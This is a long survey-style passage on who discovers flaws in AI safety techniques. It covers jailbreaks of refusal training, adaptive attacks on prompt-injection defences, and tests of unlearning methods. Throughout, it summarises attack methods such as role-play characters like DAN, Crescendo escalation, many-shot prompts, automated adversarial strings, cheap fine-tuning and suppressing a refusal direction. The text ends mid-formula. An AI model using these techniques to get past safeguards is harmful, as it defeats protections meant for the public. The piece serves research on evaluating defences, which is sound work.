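# Who finds the flaws in AI safety techniques, and why

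## Safety techniques, the claims made for them and the people who test them

AI safety techniques are methods for preventing an AI model from causing harm, or for detecting when it does. Those that have to withstand an attacker are called defences. Researchers and companies regularly announce new techniques, usually with encouraging test results, but many fail once someone else seriously tries to break them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) complained in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most defences against deliberately misleading inputs at the time were quickly broken. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve recent defences for language models, although the reported failure rates for most of them had been near zero.

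The finder of a flaw is whoever first shows publicly that a technique fails. Some finders work for the company that built the technique, some work for its competitors or for a government, and some look for flaws in their spare time. Anyone who funds the search for flaws should take into account which of these groups find them and with what access.

### Models and techniques

A language model is a program that generates text using patterns it learned from a very large amount of writing. These patterns are stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of its neural network affect one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into two main stages. Developers first expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, then refine its behaviour using less computing power and a lot of human labour.

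The second stage teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. People rate the model's answers, and training rewards the kinds they prefer. If raters prefer a polite refusal over bomb-making instructions, the model learns to give one. Developers also devise their own attacks and train the model to withstand them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests.

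Refusal training changes a model's behaviour but can leave dangerous knowledge intact. Unlearning targets that knowledge through further training with specialised algorithms. It is meant to suppress a dangerous capability, such as expertise in biological weapons, without affecting the rest of the model. If it worked fully, a jailbreak could not recover the capability.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a technique, called circuit breakers, that acts on a model's internal states, the patterns of numbers that form inside the network as it works. The training redirects the states that lead to harmful output, so that a model that has started a harmful answer becomes incoherent or refuses. The technique is attractive because it should work the same way regardless of which trick started the answer.

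A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some condition inside a model, such as deception. It reads the model's internal states without changing them and flags the pattern that matches the condition.

Safety classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that scan the conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it calls these requests a safety margin and argues that many jailbreaks get the model to answer only requests within this margin. Anthropic also uses access controls, safety training and offline monitoring, so an attacker may have to get through several layers.

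A watermark is a signal that a developer hides in a model's text or images. A detector can later pick it up as evidence that a machine made the content. Watermarks can fail if someone removes the signal from machine-made content or adds it to content that a person made.

### The evidence behind a claim of safety

Most claims for a safety technique rest on an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test requests, on which an attack defeats the defence. Researchers measure it using a set of requests that the model ought to refuse. Zou and colleagues, for instance, tested a version of Meta's Llama 3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. They gave it harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, both plainly and under nine kinds of attack. The ordinary refusal-trained model complied in 38.1% of cases on average, and the same model with circuit breakers,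 the defence being tested, complied in 3.8%. Because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score, they also had to show that the model was still useful. Its score on a common test of conversational ability fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00.

Rates like these depend on how the answers are graded. Another model often does the grading, and Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can mislead that model as well as the defence. They checked their own successful attacks by hand.

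The number also means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, because without one a claim is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. For a chatbot, the threat model might describe a member of the public who can only type. For a model with open weights, it has to include people who retrain the model. An attack refutes a claim only if it stays within the stated threat model. If researchers claim that a defence protects against changes to an image up to a certain size, a bigger change may reveal something useful about the defence, but Carlini and colleagues would not call it a break.

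To claim that a technique is robust is to claim that no attack allowed by the threat model works, which Carlini and colleagues call "a negative goal". A single successful attack disproves the claim, but failed attacks are much weaker evidence for it. If a thousand prompts drawn at random from a large pool all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the pool would succeed, but in a pool of a million that could still be nearly 3,000 prompts. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. Attackers also don't choose prompts at random. They search for one that works, and once they find it they can reuse it or post it online.

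Even a thousand failed attacks reveal little about a defence if the attacks were weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a way to check this. Researchers build a version of the defence with a known flaw and run the same attack on it. If the attack doesn't find the flaw, its failure against the real defence is very weak evidence that the defence works.

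A successful attack on a safety technique shows that the claim made for it was wrong and the tests behind that claim were inadequate, but the underlying idea may still work. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks on thirteen defences but cautions that some versions of the same techniques may improve robustness, provided that someone tests them properly.

Some companies make weaker claims, which are harder to refute. Anthropic holds that full resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any AI model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it reported that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards of that model, released in June 2026, without finding a universal jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak would not contradict that statement. Neither would a universal one found later, though it would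 show that thousands of hours had not been enough.

### What the attacker knows and can reach

A static attack is one that testers reuse from earlier work, typically a list of prompts that once defeated another model. An adaptive attack is designed for the specific defence being tested. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines it as an attack constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defence works and limited only by the threat model. If its developers then patch the defence, testers have to start again, because an adaptive attack must take account of the patch.

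Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting, which marks trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's instructions. Both defences are meant to stop a model from obeying orders hidden in material it is processing. Static attacks from a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1%, while an adaptive attack had success rates above 95% against both defences.

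An attacker's access to the model is separate from their knowledge of the defence. White-box access includes the weights and internal states, which lets an attacker calculate how a small change to the input would alter what the model does. Black-box access includes only inputs and outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access further by whether the attacker sees the model's numerical scores for each possible next word or only the finished text. Carlini and colleagues point out that a defence that survives white-box attack should also survive black-box attack, but the reverse does not follow.

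An attacker can know a lot about a defence without having the model's weights. MELON, a defence against hidden instructions, runs the model a second time with a dummy instruction and compares the two runs. Nasr and colleagues beat it 76% of the time with an automated search that used no knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time when they assumed the attacker had read MELON's paper and code. Neither search needed access to the model's weights. Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in computer security, is that designers should assume the attacker knows how the system works, and should keep secret only something small and replaceable, like an encryption key.

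Keeping a model's weights private protects it less than one might expect. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes an attack found by an automated search that needed white-box access, so the researchers ran it on models with open weights. The strings of characters it produced also got harmful answers out of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private.

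### Kinds of finder

Finders differ in their relation to the technique and to the organisation behind it.

| Kind of finder | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Authors | The people who proposed the technique |
| Other insiders | Colleagues at the organisation that built the technique who did not propose it |
| Researchers at rival companies | Staff of another company that develops AI models |
| Academics | University staff and students |
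| Independent researchers | People at a nonprofit, small firm or training programme, outside both the universities and the organisation that built the technique |
| Government testers | Staff of a public body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who test models or safeguards |
| Business partners | Staff of a company with a commercial tie to the developer, for example one that resells its models |
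| Hobbyists | People who test models unpaid and without an institutional role in research |

Several of these groups may test the same product. Anthropic says that its internal teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. After the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way round them, as Anthropic later acknowledged. Amazon is to some extent a rival, since it also develops models, but it is also a business partner because its cloud service offers Anthropic's models to customers.

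Hobbyists are the hardest group to classify, because many use pseudonyms and an outsider can rarely tell whether someone pays them. Their claims can also be hard to judge. SecurityWeek, a security news outlet, reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted sensitive information from Fable 5 and posted screenshots as evidence. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. Whether this counts as finding a flaw depends on the threat model, meaning what the company had promised to block.

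### Attributing a find

Credit goes by the earliest dated public document that shows the failure. A finder's affiliation is the one that held on that date, and a team from several kinds of organisation counts as mixed. (A find that nobody publishes leaves no document, so the public record is biased from the start.)

Who gets credit for the 2023 attack on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude depends on which document one consults. When the attack came out that July, Carnegie Mellon University, in *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, credited four people: the professors Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, the PhD student Andy Zou and the alumnus Zifan Wang. The institutions were the university and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which makes the find part academic and part independent. The project page of Zou, Wang and colleagues lists six authors, adding Nicholas Carlini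 and Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind. Anyone using that list would count a rival company among the finders and, for Bard, which was Google's own chatbot, an insider. Gray Swan AI, a small firm, uses the words "we published" on its website's page for *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, so a reader might credit the firm.

Some teams deliberately bring together people from different organisations. Nasr and colleagues came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, two universities, two smaller organisations and a training programme. One of the twelve defences they broke was Google's Model Armor, so the Google DeepMind members were insiders for that defence and outsiders for most of the others. By the time of that work, Carlini had moved to Anthropic and Nasr to OpenAI.

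Some researchers also move between attack and defence. In June 2024, eleven months after their attack, Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson co-wrote a paper with Gray Swan on a defence called circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues tested it against attacks including their own from the year before, whose success rate on Llama 3 fell from 44.5% to 2.5%. Others have gone from defence to attack. Chawin Sitawarin co-wrote StruQ, a 2024 defence against hidden instructions, with David Wagner, who had helped to break a batch of image defences in 2018. In 2025 Sitawarin, by then at Google DeepMind, was on the team that broke StruQ in every case they tried.

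## Refusal training: users, academics and company researchers

Companies teach language models to refuse mainly by training them on people's ratings, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI and Anthropic published versions of the method for general-purpose assistants in early 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF, that November, and users got around its refusals within hours.

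### How human comparisons become refusals

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer.

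The scores have a definite meaning. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 means a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

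In the last step the language model answers a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise is, on average,

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer and π₀ is the probability it gave before this step began. The second term penalises the model for moving away from its earlier self, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without it, the model may drift towards strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. OpenAI's final version also included a term that preserved the model's performance on ordinary text.

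These formulas contain no term for harm. The reward model learns whatever the contractors prefer, and OpenAI had them put helpfulness first during training. InstructGPT therefore followed most harmful instructions, which Ouyang and colleagues called perhaps its greatest limitation. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

To train a model to refuse, a developer also needs comparisons about harm. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected them. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and at each turn picked the more harmful of two responses. Anthropic trained its reward model to score those responses lower, and also trained it on separate comparisons about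 helpfulness. A polite refusal to plan the robbery then scores higher than a plan, so the final training step makes refusals more likely.

The two sets of comparisons conflict. When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model mainly on one set, it did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture worked reasonably well, but the model still had to learn the boundary between helpful and harmful from examples. Those examples covered only the kinds of request that crowdworkers had thought of.

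### The claims of 2022

OpenAI made modest claims about safety. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and InstructGPT models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their models were neither fully aligned nor fully safe. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues made stronger claims, describing their models as "both very helpful and much less harmful", with almost no loss of the larger models' other abilities. That December, *Constitutional AI* (2022), another Anthropic paper, repeated that training on both sets of comparisons had made a model significantly more harmless than training on helpfulness alone.

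Anthropic also had evidence from people who were trying to make the models misbehave. For the paper *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) hired 324 crowdworkers to red-team four types of model in three sizes, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses. The workers made 38,961 attempts without knowing which model they were talking to, and rated their own success from 0 to 4. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. This gave reason to hope that refusal training would work even better on larger models.

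This was a serious test by the standards of 2022, but it did not resemble what came next. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. Anthropic paid most workers per set of five conversations, so they earned nothing extra for spending a whole day on one refusal. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, an average of about 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else.

No company had claimed that its refusals would withstand every attacker. OpenAI warned in its launch post that ChatGPT "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and asked users for feedback. The jailbreaks that followed still showed how little effort it took to defeat a model that was, by its developers' measurements, much safer than its predecessors.

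### ChatGPT's users

ChatGPT gained a million users within days, according to *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, a report from that week that described "an avalanche of tweets" from people testing its limits. Popular Science's *OpenAI's new chatbot offers solid conversations and fewer hot takes* noted that people could manipulate the chatbot into giving dangerous answers. In many of the early tricks, a user asked the model to play a character who had no rules, and the model answered in character. The best-known character was DAN, short for "do anything now".

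These finders needed a free account and skill with words. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), a user study with 92 participants of varied backgrounds, found that people with no training in computing or language models wrote working jailbreaks, though those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to do better.

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the largest early study of what users had found. The team, from a German security research centre and the company NetApp, gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. The team classed 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mainly using labels that users had given them. Three people then checked a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

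The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared only one. Another 28 accounts kept improving and sharing theirs for more than 100 days. The most active user posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly adapted their methods to newer models. As with Anthropic's crowdworkers, a few people did much of the sustained work.

To measure how well the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues grouped similar ones into 131 families and took five prompts from each of the 11 largest. They combined each prompt with 390 questions from 13 categories that OpenAI's rules prohibited, and asked each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 tests. An attempt counted as a success only if the model answered the question.

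GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak and an average of 68.5% with one. The average understates the effect because GPT-3.5 already answered most questions in some categories, including 97% of those on political lobbying. It answered only 5% of the questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak, but 52% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best. Five of the jailbreak prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days.

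OpenAI did respond. The same prompts worked about as well on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as on the March version, but on the November version their average success rate fell to 10%. Shen and colleagues noticed that the November version refused even to add one and one when the request was inside a known jailbreak prompt, and inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts. Small changes of wording got past the safeguard and raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%. Testing only the original prompts had made the November model look much safer than it was against anyone willing to rephrase them.

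### Explanations from outside the companies

By mid-2023 the public had hundreds of working jailbreaks but no good explanation of why they worked. In *Jailbroken* (July 2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, traced the failures to two properties of the training.

Wei and his co-authors called the first weakness "competing objectives". A model learns to follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and training penalises it for turning down harmless instructions. An attacker can exploit this with an instruction that looks harmless but is hard to follow while refusing. Bai and colleagues had measured this conflict more than a year earlier, but treated it as a problem of balancing two kinds of training data. Wei and his co-authors showed that it could also be used to design attacks.

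The second property is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from a very wide range of text, but its safety training covers far less. It can therefore understand requests in forms that its safety training did not cover, and may answer them. There is no obvious fix, because each new ability may open another gap.

Wei and his co-authors used the two ideas to design new attacks, with only the access a paying customer has. Combinations of these attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests they tried on GPT-4 and on Anthropic's Claude, including every request in a set from the companies' own red teaming. Their explanation deserves some confidence because it led to better attacks than trial and error had. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) further supports mismatched generalisation, with evidence that attack techniques a model resists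 one at a time can succeed in combination.

Later the same month, Zou, Wang and colleagues published an automated attack that produced strings of characters that worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Hobbyists had relied on stories, fictional characters and persuasion, but these strings were mostly gibberish to a human reader, which showed that models could fail without being persuaded. Nearly three years later, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with this class of attack. He pointed to the company's classifiers as the relevant work, rather than to better refusal training.

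Another weakness appeared after OpenAI began letting customers retrain, or fine-tune, GPT-3.5 in August 2023. By October, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) had shown in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that training the model on a handful of harmful examples removed most of its refusals, for less than 20 cents. Harmless training data also weakened the refusals, though less. The team came from Princeton, Virginia Tech, Stanford and IBM. Customers could change the model's weights without seeing them, so the team's access was neither white-box nor black-box in the usual sense.

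In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave a possible reason why refusals are so easy to remove. The project grew out of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and the team first published its results online in April 2024. They studied 13 chat models with open weights and found in each a single pattern in the internal states that largely controlled refusal. Suppressing the pattern made the model answer harmful requests with little loss of general ability, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Because the weights are open, anyone who downloads one of these models can change the pattern. The study could not show whether refusal works the same way in models with private weights.

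### What company researchers found

OpenAI knew about jailbreaks before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to its *GPT-4 System Card*, the company had given more than 50 outside experts early access to the model, starting the previous August. OpenAI used their findings to improve the training, and reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for prohibited content. It also acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked, which is an unusual disclosure for a developer to make alongside such a claim. The testing gave OpenAI months to fix flaws before the public saw them, but users quickly found more.

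A year later Anthropic published an attack on its own models and its competitors'. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) exploited the increasingly long prompts that models could accept. Models learn from their prompts as well as from training, and a long enough prompt can teach them to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. The attack became predictably more effective as the prompt grew. It also tended to work better on larger models, which learn more readily from their prompts, so the hopeful trend that Ganguli and colleagues had found in 2022 did not extend to this kind of attack. Further refusal training only increased the length of prompt that an attacker needed. Outsiders could have discovered the attack, but only someone who controlled the training of a leading model could test whether more refusal training would protect that model. Anthropic warned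 other developers before publishing.

The same week, Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan of Microsoft published Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). Crescendo starts with an innocent conversation and moves towards the harmful request in small steps, each building on the model's previous answer. It exposes a weakness in refusals that depend mainly on how alarming the latest message looks. It needed only ordinary chat access and worked on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

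Crescendo tested none of Microsoft's own models, although people often class it as an insider find because its researchers worked for Microsoft, a large AI company. Microsoft was OpenAI's business partner, with a large investment in the company and a cloud service that sold its models, and it competed with the other companies whose models were tested. Its researchers had strong reasons to care whether OpenAI's models were safe, but they were not testing a refusal technique of their own.

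### Access and contribution

| Find | First public | Finder | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompts | December 2022 | Mostly hobbyists | Free chat account |
| Testing of GPT-4 before release | March 2023 | Insiders and invited experts | Unreleased versions of the model |
| Two causes of failure (*Jailbroken*) | July 2023 | Academics | Black-box |
| Automated strings | July 2023 | Mixed | White-box on open models, then black-box on private ones |
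| Survey of shared prompts (Shen and colleagues) | August 2023 | Mixed, mainly academic | Public forums and black-box |
| Removal of refusals by fine-tuning | October 2023 | Mixed, mainly academic | Paid fine-tuning service; open weights |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | April 2024 | Insiders (for Claude), with academics | Black-box, plus control of training |
| Crescendo | April 2024 | Business partner and rival | Black-box |
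| Single refusal direction | April 2024 | Mixed, mainly independent | White-box on open models |

Users made the first public discoveries, despite having the least access of anyone. They rarely explained the flaws or measured them reliably. Academics did both, often using the users' prompts. Wei and his co-authors analysed jailbreaks that were already in circulation, and the survey by Shen and colleagues also depended on them. For these two studies, the academics' advantage over users was time and method rather than access. The work on internal states, however, was possible only where a company had released a model's weights.

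Company researchers also learned from the hobbyists. One member of a professional red team told Inie, Stray and Derczynski (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023) that the team had begun with an academic framework for attacking AI systems. When the team turned to language models, it started over and did what "literally every Twitter user" had been doing for months.

The order of discovery doesn't prove that outsiders are better at finding flaws. ChatGPT had a million users in its first week, while OpenAI gave about 50 outside experts early access to GPT-4. Even if each expert could find as many flaws as a thousand ordinary users, the public would have had a large advantage in numbers. Companies may also have fixed flaws without disclosing them.

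### Why hobbyists do it

In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. They began with the most active people in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. These interviews are the best evidence on hobbyists' motives, but many of the interviewees were not hobbyists. They included researchers and engineers at Microsoft, Google and several universities, along with an artist, a game designer and someone who managed the inventory of a cannabis farm.

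Most did it in their own time because they enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Many were curious about a technology that was new to everyone, and some spent an hour or two on experiments they hadn't planned. Outside the professional teams, an attack usually took between 15 minutes and an afternoon.

Concern about AI was another common motive. One interviewee wanted to show the public, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman in particular, that the safeguards would fail as soon as someone clever attacked them. Others hoped to warn developers against building products on models that strangers could take over. Social credit mattered too, since a good jailbreak could reach a hundred thousand people. One interviewee openly hoped to be offered a job jailbreaking models.

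Reputation depends on publishing, which helps to explain why so many flaws were made public so quickly. Publishing also shows each attack to people who might misuse it and to the company that can block it. Some hobbyists preferred to keep their attacks working. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking one another not to share prompts on public sites, and one family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

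The interviewees all said their intentions were harmless, as one would expect of people who agreed to be interviewed. The interviews also took place within two months of ChatGPT's launch, before companies offered large rewards for jailbreaks and before a jailbreak could get a model withdrawn from sale.

### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known hobbyist of the following years is Pliny the Liberator, who specialises in breaking models quickly. In May 2024 Pliny jailbroke OpenAI's GPT-4o within hours of its launch. Later that month Pliny released a jailbroken version through OpenAI's own store for customised chatbots, and OpenAI took it down. Pliny also broke a model protected by circuit breakers that year. According to the personal blog post *the man who breaks every ai in hours*, Pliny had more than 100,000 followers and no background in coding, and no major company's model had lasted 24 hours.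 The post is a fan's account, the record it describes consists largely of Pliny's own posts, and nobody publishes a list of failed attempts.

In 2022, a screenshot of a chatbot giving a forbidden answer was enough to show that someone had got past its refusal training. Such claims became harder to judge as companies added other safeguards. Pliny's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026, concerned harmful material on hacking and chemistry. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reported that Pliny had used several AI agents together. Pliny also posted what was supposedly the model's system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives it), but Anthropic did not confirm that it was real. Anthropic denied the jailbreak, but Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken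 Within Days* (2026) stated as fact that someone had got past the model's restriction on cyberattacks.

Four days after the launch, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. ITWeb Brainstorm's *Fix this code* (2026) reported that officials cited a jailbreak they had discovered and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify a recall.

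In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but decided not to release it, out of concern that it might lead to more bans on models. The claim is plausible, because *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies's account of work by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that his team found universal jailbreaks in every leading model they examined, although each now took much more effort. But Pliny's announcement doesn't count as a find without a published attack or an outside test.

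Pliny could have told the developers privately, but private reporting is unreliable. Shen and colleagues reported their results to five organisations in 2023, and only one had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted their paper. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and dependable way to report a jailbreak. A hobbyist who fears that publication will get a model banned may therefore tell no one how the attack works, so the developer doesn't learn what to fix.

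## Unlearning: claims of erased knowledge and who tested them

Unlearning is meant to go further than refusal training. The Center for AI Safety, on its page for *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether", whereas existing safeguards only taught models to suppress it. This claim is about what the weights contain as well as how the model answers, so testers can challenge it by retraining the model or examining its internal states, even if they never find a jailbreak.

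### What removal would mean

Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and its developer wants to remove that fact. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ask what would have happened if the right answer had been 1949. If unlearning really removes the fact, the weights should come out the same in either case, apart from the randomness of training, and nobody could infer the year from them. With Y for the answer, θ for the weights after training and U for the unlearning process, the condition is

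I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. A model that refuses to give the year, or has learned to give a wrong one, fails the test if the right year is still recoverable from its weights.

A developer could meet this standard by retraining the model without the unwanted text, but this is rarely practical. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 took more than 184,000 hours of processor time to train, and a developer would have to repeat the training for every new item the model should forget.

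### Making Llama forget Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), the Microsoft researchers Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a version of Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books, using a shortcut that took about one hour of processor time. Six months later, they published the Crescendo jailbreak.

They couldn't simply penalise the model for predicting the books correctly. Most words in a novel are ordinary English, and a model that learned not to follow "my name is" with a name would lose much more than Harry Potter. They instead estimated what a model that had never read the books would predict, and trained Llama to predict that:

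1. They trained a copy of the model further on the books, until it produced Harry Potter material at the slightest hint.
2. They had GPT-4 pick out distinctive terms and suggest generic replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". This gave them a dictionary of about 1,500 terms.
3. They ran the original model on the disguised text to get a score b for each possible next word, and ran the over-trained copy on the real text to get a score r. The generic score was g = b − α · max(0, r − b), which lowers the score of any word that the over-trained copy favours. The number α sets how strongly.
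4. They fine-tuned the original model on the real text, using the word with the highest generic score as the correct answer at each point.

After unlearning, the model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". On 300 prompts meant to draw out Harry Potter content, its score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.29 to 0.007. Its results on common benchmarks hardly changed.

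In their abstract, Eldan and Russinovich wrote that they "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content". They were more careful later in the paper. They reported a few leaks, such as Hogwarts appearing in a list of fictional schools, and judged that none went beyond what one could learn from Wikipedia. They also compared testing unlearning to jailbreaking and conceded that their prompts might miss what an attacker could extract, so they put the model online and encouraged others to look for remnants.

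### What people found in the model

Several people took up the invitation four months later, in February 2024. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) used white-box access to alter the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. The attack changed the model's answer about who Harry Potter's best friends were from Sarah and Tom to Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger.

Adam Shostack of the University of Washington, who had written a book on threat modelling, ran a much smaller test. In *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), he describes downloading the model to a 2019 iMac and typing in ten prompts. Two answers named Harry Potter and two others came close. One answer called "muggle" a term from the Harry Potter series but attributed the series to Terry Pratchett, and another described a villain called Voldemar Grunther. Shostack had expected to need harder questions, but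 the first mentions of Harry Potter appeared while he was still checking that his software worked.

Shostack admits he had not read the whole paper before he started, and he thinks this helped. If he had known the method replaced more than a thousand terms, he would have assumed "muggle" was one of them and would probably not have tried it. He calls this avoiding anchoring, the tendency to stay close to what you learn first. This is one person's account of one small experiment, and adaptive attacks usually benefit from detailed knowledge of a defence. But it takes little effort to have a few testers start before they read how a defence works.

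His result contradicts the abstract of *Who's Harry Potter?* more than it contradicts the paper's results, since the meaning of "muggle" is the sort of Wikipedia-level knowledge that Eldan and Russinovich had already seen leak. Ten prompts also can't show how much the model retained, which Lynch, Guo and colleagues measured in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024). Their paper came out in February, a few weeks before Shostack's. The team came from four universities, and its three lead authors had support from MATS, the training programme behind the refusal-direction study.

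Unlearning held up fairly well by the original measure. The model's familiarity score was 77% below ordinary Llama 2's. The score rose when the team tried jailbreaks or included lines from the first book in the prompt, but it stayed below Llama 2's. Retraining on about a tenth of the books' text brought it close to the original model's score.

The model did much better when the team asked trivia questions. It answered short questions slightly better than ordinary Llama 2 did, and probes could read the right answers to easy questions from its internal states just as accurately. Lynch and colleagues plausibly explained that the method had trained the model not to produce Harry Potter terms when continuing a story, which is what the familiarity score measures, but had not trained it to avoid answering trivia questions. The method also made the model less familiar with English mythology, damage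 that the original tests missed.

The form of the question may also explain why two tests in other languages seem to conflict. Lynch and colleagues translated the story prompts into Russian and Spanish and found that the unlearning largely carried over. Two months later, *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reported that the model readily gave facts about Harry Potter when asked direct questions in Russian.

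It is hard to say who first found remnants of the erased knowledge. Lynch and colleagues describe their trivia test as similar to experiments that Shi and colleagues ran in 2023, so evidence of remnants may predate the 2024 papers. Everyone known by name to have found them worked outside Microsoft, using a model that Microsoft had released for free.

### RMU and the WMDP benchmark

After the demonstration on a children's book, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied unlearning to knowledge that might help someone build a weapon. The large team, led from the Center for AI Safety, the University of California, Berkeley, and the company Scale AI, spent over $200,000 on 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material, because publishing the material itself would help attackers. Each question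 has four options, so a model without this knowledge should score about 25%.

The team released an unlearning method with the benchmark in March 2024. According to the project's notes, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, they replaced it in April with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a simpler method that performed about as well.

RMU fine-tunes a model on two collections of text, one hazardous and one harmless. Arditi and Chughtai's *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024) sets out the two parts of its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Together they give

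L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

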